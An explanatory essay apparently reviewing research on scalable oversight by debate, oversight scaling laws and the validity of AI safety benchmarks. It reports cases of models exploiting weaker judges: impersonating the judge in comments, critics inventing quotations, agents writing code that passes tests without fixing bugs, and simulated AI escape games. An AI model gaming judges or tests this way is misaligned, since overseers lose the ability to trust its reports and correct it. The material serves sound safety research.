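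The other option is to show a weaker model everything the stronger one sees. This judge may fail for the right reason, because it can't work out the answer, but the gap in ability between the two models is often small. One judge in Elasky and colleagues' experiments could solve 65% of the programming problems by itself, and the model it was judging could solve 74%. Both were Qwen models, and two models from one family may share blind spots that a person and a superhuman system would not.

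### What an adviser earns by lying

Judge accuracy is the obvious score for an oversight procedure, but Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give an example of how it can mislead. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. A judge who believed whatever this adviser said would be just as accurate without providing any oversight.

Their alternative, the agent score difference, is what an adviser earns by arguing for the truth minus what it earns by arguing for a falsehood:

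agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after an adviser argues for it, and p_false is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after an adviser argues for that instead. The two come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. The judge who believes everything assigns both answers a probability of 1, so p_true − p_false is zero.

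An example with invented numbers shows what a good procedure should do. Suppose a homeowner's roof needs only a repair. If a lone roofer admits this, the homeowner ends up 90% sure of it. If he instead claims that the roof needs replacing, the homeowner ends up 70% sure of that. The agent score difference is log 0.9 − log 0.7, or about 0.25 with natural logarithms. When a rival roofer objects, the homeowner ends up 85% sure of the honest claim or 15% sure of the dishonest one, and the difference rises to 1.73. The rival makes the honest roofer slightly less convincing but removes most of the reward for lying.

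Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues demonstrated the measure on 100 school maths questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as advisers, some of which had a calculator that the judge lacked. They reported the results on a different scale, which avoids the infinite values logarithms can produce. By their formula, the score is twice the difference between p_true and p_false, so it runs from −2 to 2.

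Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the number of turns and whether the debaters spoke at the same time. The judge's unaided opinion scored 1.24, so debate added less than 0.2. Hearing one side's argument scored 1.23, no better than the unaided opinion. Consultancy, in which the judge can question a lone adviser, did worst. It scored between 0.28 and 0.37, apparently because the conversation made this judge easier to manipulate. Debates between more persuasive models gave the truth a larger advantage, which is encouraging if the trend continues, though it is based on five adviser set-ups.

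The advisers were only following instructions, and none had practised against this judge. Averaging can also obscure a serious failure. A procedure that scored 1.4 on 99 questions and −2 on the hundredth, where the judge was completely deceived, would still average 1.37. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that later work should look at the worst scores, since a superhuman system might need to get only one harmful action past its overseer.

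### Extending the trend to larger gaps

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how oversight gets harder as the gap widens. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If an overseer has rating G and the system it oversees has rating H, then:

chance that oversight succeeds = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a system rated 400 points higher leaves the overseer with about 9%.

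Engels and colleagues had many pairs of language models play four games. They used the results to give each model two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as the system trying to defeat oversight. They plotted these against the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two answers. The slopes of the fitted lines show which side gains more from general ability. In Mafia, for example, overseers gained more than deceivers.

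They used these lines to study a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. If one large step had a 50% chance of success, replacing it with two smaller steps at 80% each would raise the chance to 64%. The table gives their estimates for a system 400 points above the first overseer in general rating, using the best number of steps for each game.

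| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw that another model put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

At this gap, the estimate for debate is far higher than the rest but barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The estimates generally fall further as the gap grows.

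All four figures assume that the fitted lines continue without levelling off. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers beat the weakest overseers only about half the time, so the 10.0% figure seems to depend on attackers improving well beyond anything Engels and colleagues observed.

The attackers also had little chance to become good at attacking. Engels and colleagues instructed the models to deceive rather than training them to, because they couldn't retrain the many models that companies keep private. They name this as a limitation. More capable models wrote more backdoors that worked, but the working ones were no better hidden. In Wargames, more capable models were hardly better at escaping. These results could mean that ability doesn't help much in these games, or that nobody had trained the models to use it. If the second is true, the attackers' lines are too low and oversight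 is harder than the estimates suggest.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps a weak judge who can see the whole problem. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that a program can check.

1. A stronger model proposes a solution.
2. A second copy of it, the critic, decides whether it agrees.
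3. Both make their case over two rounds.
4. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct.

In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge who approves everything does badly.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Each solves alone | Gain from the critic, in points |
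|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two results could be due to chance. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, it reduced judges' approval of wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

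Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. The size of the gap between critic and judge doesn't explain the pattern. In samples of the gpt-oss judge's correct verdicts, the judge had done its own checking in 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 31% with one. They acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. If their explanation is right, a wider gap would give the critic more to contribute but make the judge less able to check it.

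This study puts the least pressure on the judge, because neither the proposer nor the critic was asked to deceive. The proposer tried to solve the problem, and the critic was free to agree. The results provide good evidence that a second opinion can help a weak judge, but little evidence about whether the judge could withstand an adviser trying to mislead it.

### Advisers that learn to win

Optimizing a model against a judge is a harder test than asking the model to argue for a false answer, because optimization selects the arguments that the judge gets wrong. Suppose one in 100 arguments for false answers would fool a judge. An adviser that offers a single argument succeeds 1% of the time, but one that can try 100 independent arguments on a copy of the judge and submit the most convincing succeeds 63% of the time. A procedure can therefore pass the easier test and fail the harder one with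 the same judge, much as image defences survived weak attacks but not stronger ones.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, ran roughly this experiment in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). It generated 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and selected more and more strongly for the ones a weaker judge preferred. On programming problems, the judge became more confident as the solutions became less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect, though choosing the critic's most effective arguments gave almost no further benefit. Selection works on one question at a time, so a model can't learn from it a trick that works on every question.

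In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit a weaker judge. They trained a Gemini model on competition-style maths problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker, unchanging Gemini judge accepted its answer. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and did so in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

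They then trained the same model to also act as a critic, rewarding the critic whenever the judge rejected a solution. The judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy no longer collapsed as training continued. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers.

This is the best evidence so far that debate can survive optimization, but Kenton and colleagues had to intervene to get it. In early runs, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing very long critiques, which impressed the judge. They fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, and they think debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default. When they weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations. The word limit blocks one exploit that they noticed, and a critic that is more capable or trained for longer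 might find another.

Results from other training experiments also vary. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections. In the short-story experiments, training debaters to win made the judge more accurate. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, debate was the only procedure tested there in which stronger advisers significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

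Testing the trained adviser with a different judge may not reveal the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained against AI judges learned to give adversarial answers that also scored highly on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark. It also reports that even GPT-4.1, a strong judge, was vulnerable.

### Whether an AI judge resembles a human one

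If people will be the overseers, experiments with AI judges are useful only if people respond to debate similarly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with unfamiliar scientific topics. Human participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single adviser didn't help them.

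AI judges responded differently to such debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other models showed no clear change.

The title's contrast is somewhat too strong, because many of the AI judges already knew most of the answers and had less room to improve. When Carro and colleagues told the larger models to start with a general belief about the topic, which was false half the time, accuracy before the debate was close to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then gained about 10 points and GPT-4o about 7, while three others barely changed. People gained 16 points but ended only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. An experiment with one AI judge could therefore make debate look better or worse for people than it is. These debaters were also only following instructions, so the study doesn't show how people would cope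 with an adviser trained to exploit them.

Kenton and colleagues point out that human judges may be the wrong comparison. Developers might use each generation of models to judge the next, in which case a slightly weaker model from the same family is a realistic overseer. That is a good defence of experiments with small capability gaps, but people would then be relying on judgements several steps removed from their own, so the reliability of the whole chain would matter more.

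### What would settle the question

Extrapolation can reasonably be defended because a trend measured over several capability gaps is better evidence than a single result or an argument with no data. Engels and colleagues observe that regulators set numerical safety limits for aircraft and nuclear reactors, while most guarantees for chains of oversight have been qualitative. Extrapolation produces a numerical estimate that critics can correct, even if it is rough.

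The defence is weaker when the trend comes from unoptimized advisers, because future training will optimize them. It also assumes that oversight declines smoothly. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) contrasts Engels and colleagues' approach with its own theory, which holds that oversight cannot certify some things at any gap because the verdict depends on distinctions the judge can't draw unaided. If such distinctions matter, success at small gaps might not reveal them.

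Researchers could test the extrapolation on existing models. They would keep one judge fixed and train a series of increasingly capable advisers against it, each until its reward stopped rising. Some advisers should earn reward only when the judge accepts a false answer, which would bring the test closer to the worst case that Carlini recommends considering. Before testing the largest capability gap between adviser and judge, the researchers would publish a forecast based on the smaller gaps, then compare it with the result. They should also repeat part of the experiment with human judges, and include problems that the judge can't solve even with unlimited time.

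If the forecasts held, and the procedures that did best with instructed advisers also did best with trained ones, experiments with instructed advisers would deserve much more trust. If training changed the ranking, researchers who relied on a leaderboard based on instructed advisers would pick the wrong procedures. A successful forecast would cover only gaps between existing models, but researchers could repeat the test with each new generation, using the previous one as the judge.

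## Detecting drift and keeping threat models honest

Researchers must wait for new models before a forecast can expose a poor benchmark, but they can run a quicker check with existing scores. If a safety benchmark ranks models in nearly the same order as tests of maths and general knowledge do, a better score may mean only that a model is more capable.

### Comparing safety scores with capability

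*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) ran this check on dozens of models. The title means presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. A company does this if it trains a larger model, sees the truthfulness score rise as it would for almost any larger model, and announces a safer product. The check has four steps.

1. Collect the scores of many models on several tests of general ability. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 tests, which covered maths, medicine and common sense, among other things.
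2. Rescale each test so that its scores have the same average and the same spread. Otherwise a test with widely spread scores would count for more.
3. Combine the tests into the single weighted total on which the models differ most, called the first principal component. Each model's total is its capability score. This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results.
4. Rank the models by capability score and again by safety score, with the safest model first, and measure how well the two rankings agree.

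The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. If n is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and no models tie, then:

ρ = 1 − (6 × sum of all d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table shows the calculation for five invented models and two invented safety benchmarks.

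| Model | Capability rank | Truthfulness rank | d² | Jailbreak resistance rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum | | | 4 | | 26 |

For truthfulness, the Spearman correlation with capability is ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) ÷ 120 = 0.8, so the benchmark ranks the models in mostly the same order as capability does. For jailbreak resistance, ρ = 1 − (6 × 26) ÷ 120 = −0.3, so more capable models tend to do slightly worse.

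Five models are too few to test whether a benchmark tracks capability. They can be ranked in 120 ways, and 8 of those rankings would have a correlation of 0.8 or more with the capability ranking. A researcher who checked 15 benchmarks unrelated to capability would therefore expect about one false alarm. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Safety, or Just Capability?* when they compared two safety benchmarks for AI agents. The correlation between the benchmarks was −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but it was 0.02 across 18 models. A quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

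### Which benchmarks follow capability

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. The table gives some of their results. A positive number means more capable models look safer. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

| Benchmark or measure | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
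|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Classifying natural photographs that earlier models got wrong | 0.98 |
| Brier score | Matching stated confidence to results | 0.96 |
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| ANLI | Drawing inferences from text written to fool earlier models | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
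| RMS calibration error | Matching stated confidence to results | 0.20 |
| GCG | Resisting jailbreaks found with the help of gradients | −0.28 |
| Projected gradient descent at 8/255 | Resisting small changes to photographs | −0.42 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Tests described as adversarial robustness appear at both ends of this range. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on fixed sets of difficult examples are more likely to track capability than scores against adaptive attacks. That fits ImageNet-A and projected gradient descent, but it can't be the whole explanation, because their tests also included jailbreaks prepared in advance.

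ANLI shows that a benchmark can drift without anybody changing it. People wrote its questions to fool the language models of the time, and it may then have measured something distinct from general reasoning ability. Later models answer more of the questions correctly as that ability improves.

The two confidence measures have similar purposes but very different correlations, and the arithmetic explains why. Suppose one weather forecaster always claims to be 85% sure and is right 95% of the time, while another always claims to be 60% sure and is right 60% of the time. The second judges their own reliability perfectly. For forecasts like these, the Brier score, where lower is better, has two parts:

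Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The first forecaster scores 0.01 + 0.0475, or about 0.06, and the second scores 0 + 0.24. The worse-calibrated forecaster gets a much better (lower) score because the second term rewards accuracy. RMS calibration error leaves that term out. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can be useful for comparing methods on a single model, where accuracy may hardly change, but they don't trust researchers to keep using it that way. Early work on how blur and noise affect image classifiers used measures that controlled for general ability, but later papers dropped that control.

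### What the correlation can't show

A benchmark whose scores rise with general capability may still measure real progress. If a larger model stops repeating a dangerous medical myth, its users are safer, even if the model also got better at algebra. Ren and colleagues conclude that if a safety property improves whenever models grow, safety researchers can probably do more good by working on problems that growth won't fix.

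The correlation also describes a model's score on a dataset, and an experiment may measure something else. Researchers have used QuALITY in oversight experiments that measure how much a procedure such as debate helps a judge. The 0.89 correlation shows that stronger models answer the questions better, but not whether debate works. Ren and colleagues reply that many methods developed on such datasets are ordinary capability research under another name. That criticism applies to a paper that reports only higher accuracy, but much less to one that holds the models fixed and compares procedures.

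A low correlation with capability does not prove that a benchmark is valid, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero. Norm-bounded robustness passes this check with a correlation of −0.42, yet most papers on it had stopped addressing the security concern they cited. The check can detect drift towards capability, but not drift towards a separate property that nobody needed to measure.

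Comparing safety benchmarks with one another can reveal more. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure. Their relabelling test takes one benchmark and asks whether its rankings of models are closer to those of another group than to those of its own:

relabelling score = (average correlation with the other group) − (average correlation with its own group)

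The calculation ignores whether each correlation is positive or negative. A score above zero suggests that the benchmark may have the wrong label. Desai and colleagues compared how accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, correlates with reasoning and with bias, and got a score of 0.15. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

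Ren and colleagues had found a related problem with BBQ. Alongside its ambiguous questions, the benchmark includes questions that the text clearly answers, for comparison. Accuracy on these clear questions correlated with capability at 0.77, but developers still reported it as a safety result. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that companies publish with a new model. Much of the drift here came from how people used the benchmark.

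Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked models quite differently. They don't conclude that those benchmarks are bad, since a label such as "bias" may cover several unrelated problems. Benchmarks scored by a language model resembled one another more than benchmarks for the same concept did, so two deception benchmarks might agree mainly because they share a scoring method.

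The full study took about 1,050 hours on high-end processors. Desai and colleagues released their data, so the designer of a new benchmark can run some of the same models on the new benchmark and make the comparison with much less computing time.

### Chains of proxies

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., January 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that many were several steps removed from the harm they were meant to reduce, which it calls a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure. The harm might be, for example, a chatbot helping someone commit a violent crime.

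1. Researchers represent the worry with a list of violent requests.
2. They represent the chatbot's likely effect on a criminal with its reply to each request.
3. They reduce each reply to a pass if the chatbot refuses and a fail if it doesn't.
4. They report the share of passes as a safety score.

Each step can lose information that matters. A criminal might spread a plan over several innocent-looking conversations, or a reply might contain only information found in library books. Two chatbots that each fail 5 requests out of 100 would get the same score, even if one wrote insults and the other explained how to make a poison.

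These simplifications are common. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the 210 benchmarks test only risks that their designers had defined in advance, and 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and in 14 of those the distinction is based on more than the designers' own judgement. About two-thirds test single exchanges instead of longer conversations. Just two test for unforeseen kinds of failure.

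*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review of 445 language model benchmarks, also found widespread problems with construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. Agent benchmarks have some of the same weaknesses. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts 40 safety benchmarks. Of these, 28 score behaviour with fixed rules, and 24 measure only safety, so an agent that did nothing could do well on some of them.

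Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in real use and adding a safety margin, as engineers do when they design a bridge. This makes sense if the test leaves out dangerous situations. But a benchmark can also overstate a problem, as it did for the six OpenAI models that respected warnings less often in a test than in real programming work. A margin is therefore useful only if someone has checked whether the benchmark understates or overstates the risk.

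### What a threat model has to include

A threat model can make each step in such a chain visible. Carlini and colleagues require one even for work with no security purpose, because scientific claims must be falsifiable. The claim "This model contradicts its stated beliefs in fewer than 5% of these situations" is easy to test, while "This model is honest" is hard to falsify because nobody has said what would count as a counterexample.

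The adversary's goal should match the harm the defense is meant to prevent. The designer of a malware detector may worry only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, so an attack that makes a harmless program look malicious may not matter.

Carlini and colleagues follow a principle from cryptography that a defence should remain secure even when the attacker knows how it works. The defender can still keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and impossible to work out by querying the system. By the same standard, designers of alignment benchmarks can keep secret which tasks contain a planted shortcut, as long as they have software to generate new tasks. They shouldn't rely on keeping the kinds of shortcut secret, because a model may have been trained on the paper that describes them.

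The adversary's abilities need limits, but these should come from the real situation, not from what is convenient to test. Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps of gradient ascent but not 1,000. Critics must respect the limits too. If a designer claims that a defence withstands changes up to a certain size, a larger change that fools it is a useful discovery but doesn't refute the claim. This is fair to the designer, but it also lets anyone avoid refutation by choosing an adversary too weak to matter. A threat model can therefore be falsifiable but irrelevant, as the norm budget, which limits the size of the change, often was.

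### Six rules from the robustness record

The failures of robustness research suggest six rules for people who publish alignment benchmarks. Each has a cost.

| Rule | Past failure it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name a situation that motivates the benchmark | More than fifty papers shared the norm-budget rules, but few discussed a real situation at length | Realistic situations are harder to score |
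| Say what a good score would not show | A defence that held within its budget misread every digit when the background changed | Modest claims impress reviewers less |
| Test adaptively | Tailored attacks got around all thirteen defences chosen in 2020 | Days or weeks of expert work, or retraining a model to evade a detector |
| Run sanity checks | Reviewers accepted a defence whose accuracy rose under attack | A few hours, and a risk of false reassurance |
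| Pay for independent refutation | Critics had time to re-test only a small share of published defences | Money, and credit for people who publish negative results |
| Set a date for review or retirement | The norm budget stayed standard for years after critics questioned its purpose | Old and new scores become harder to compare |

Gilmer and colleagues' five kinds of attacker are a good starting point for security, but a motivating situation needn't involve a criminal. An alignment researcher might describe an office that relies on an AI agent's reports. If the purpose is purely scientific, the researcher can state the question the benchmark should help answer.

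Yu and colleagues found that only 34% of safety benchmarks include a statement of which risks they leave out, although a paragraph is enough to explain what a good score would not show. Authors may fear that reviewers will treat a list of gaps as reasons to reject the paper. Reviewers could remove much of that fear by asking for the list.

Sanity checks use cases where the right result is obvious. For example, an attacker who may change every colour value in an image by half the full range can turn any picture plain grey. If a defence still beats random guessing against this attacker, the test of that defence must be faulty. Wang and colleagues ran a similar check on R-Judge, a benchmark in which models decide whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe. They calculated the score of a hypothetical model that always answers "unsafe".

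R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, constant warnings score:

F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the imaginary model scores 0.690. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Balanced accuracy averages a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe ones, so the imaginary model, which always warns, would score only 0.5. A designer could have found this problem with a simple calculation before testing any model.

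Independent refutation is the rule that takes the most work to follow. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-tested defences for every ten that proposed them. In one re-evaluation, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them, so publishing code and trained models can remove much of the work. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that several of the most-cited agent benchmarks also needed substantial correction after independent audits. A funder could set aside part of each benchmark's grant for another team to attack it, and pay that team whether or not it finds a flaw.

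A review date is useful because a benchmark can go out of date while its scores still look good. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) notes that researchers have little guidance on when to retire a benchmark, and proposes criteria for withdrawing all or part of one. Partial retirement would suit ANLI, which might still be a reasonable test of reasoning after people stopped citing it as a test of robustness. Researchers can also set review dates for proposals, as Schwinn and colleagues did when they promised to revisit theirs.

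### A threat model for a reward hacking benchmark

To see how the rules apply, suppose a team wants to measure how often coding agents cheat on software tests. Its threat model might read as follows.

1. Situation: A software company lets an AI agent repair bugs overnight. In the morning, an engineer accepts every repair that passes the project's tests and reads only a few of them.
2. Goal: The agent tries to make the tests pass, whether or not it repairs the bug.
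3. Knowledge: The agent can read every file in the project, including the tests. It may know which kinds of shortcut the benchmark contains, but not which tasks contain them.
4. Abilities: The agent can edit any project file and run any command on its own machine for two hours. It can't reach the internet or the separate machine that records the result.
5. Score: A run counts as a hack if the tests pass and the agent has edited a test or opened a file of expected answers. (Drift would begin at this sentence.)
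6. Claim: The model hacks in fewer than 2% of runs, both on the published tasks and on any set that an outside team builds within these rules.
7. Limits: A good score would not show that the model is safe with internet access, alongside other agents or on work that has no tests.
8. Review: After 12 months, the team will compare the scores with repairs from real companies, and will withdraw the benchmark if they no longer agree.

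Everything before the marked sentence describes the company's problem, that the tests may pass while the software stays broken. The score instead checks only for two actions that a program can detect. An agent could avoid both by writing code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the right answers only for those. The benchmark would then record an honest run even though the software would still be broken.

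The program has to count something, so the sentence isn't a mistake, but it lets researchers improve the score without helping the company. To detect this, the team could ask engineers to read a random sample of accepted repairs without seeing the program's verdicts. Suppose that in the first year the program finds hacks in 10% of accepted repairs and the engineers find them in 12%. A year later, the program finds 1% and the engineers find 9%. The score has improved by 90%, but the company's problem has shrunk by only 25%. In a sample of 200 repairs, the engineers would have found 18 hacks where the program's rate predicts two, a gap too large to blame on chance.

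The claim is falsifiable, given enough runs. If a model never hacked in 100 runs, its true rate could still be about 3%, so the team would need about 150 clean runs to support a limit of 2%. The outside team should make its tasks harder than the published ones, because greater difficulty raised the exploit rate of every model Thaman tested. It could also look for new shortcuts with an automated flaw search such as BenchJack.

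Sanity checks would take an afternoon. A script that always edits the tests should have a hack rate of 100%, and a set of honest repairs by engineers should have a rate of zero. The team should also compare hack rates with capability. If stronger models nearly always hack less, the tasks may just be easy enough for them to solve without hacking.

Published threat models already contain some of these elements. Thaman calls the threat model of the Reward Hacking Benchmark "evaluation-mechanic exploitation", in which agents look for weaknesses in the task, the grading software or the workflow to raise their scores. Thaman also says that the benchmark doesn't study whether models behave differently because they know about a test. The threat model covers any weakness of this type, but the detection rules cover only six known kinds, so drift would begin there, much as it does in the invented case.

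### Whether strict rules would slow the field

Alignment researchers may object that their field is too young for such rules. People who study deception still disagree about what it is, and a strict threat model could force them to define it before they understand it. A small academic group can't pay another team to attack its work. Rules can also lead reviewers to favour the wrong papers. Carlini and colleagues call their own checklist for testing defences "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could satisfy every item. The defence by Mądry and colleagues was among the strongest then known and has lasted, but it didn't satisfy them all, so a reviewer who applied the list mechanically might have rejected it.

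This is a strong objection to applying every rule to every paper, but the rules can depend on what a paper claims. A researcher who reports that a model misled someone in one experiment needs to describe the situation and say what the result doesn't show. Anyone who claims that a detector catches deception should also test it adaptively. Independent refutation can wait until other people rely on the scores, for example when a developer cites them to justify releasing a model. Mądry and colleagues would have done well under these rules, because they defined their adversary exactly and attacked their own defence hard.

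Robustness researchers had few such rules in the early years, and others had to find their errors later. A young field has fewer people to do that work, which is a reason to start with the checks that take the least effort.

Somebody still has to decide when a benchmark has become important enough for outsiders to attack it. A developer that cites the score can best afford to pay for the attack, but it also has the most to lose if the attack succeeds. It would be safer for the developer to pay into a fund and let a conference or research institute choose the attackers.
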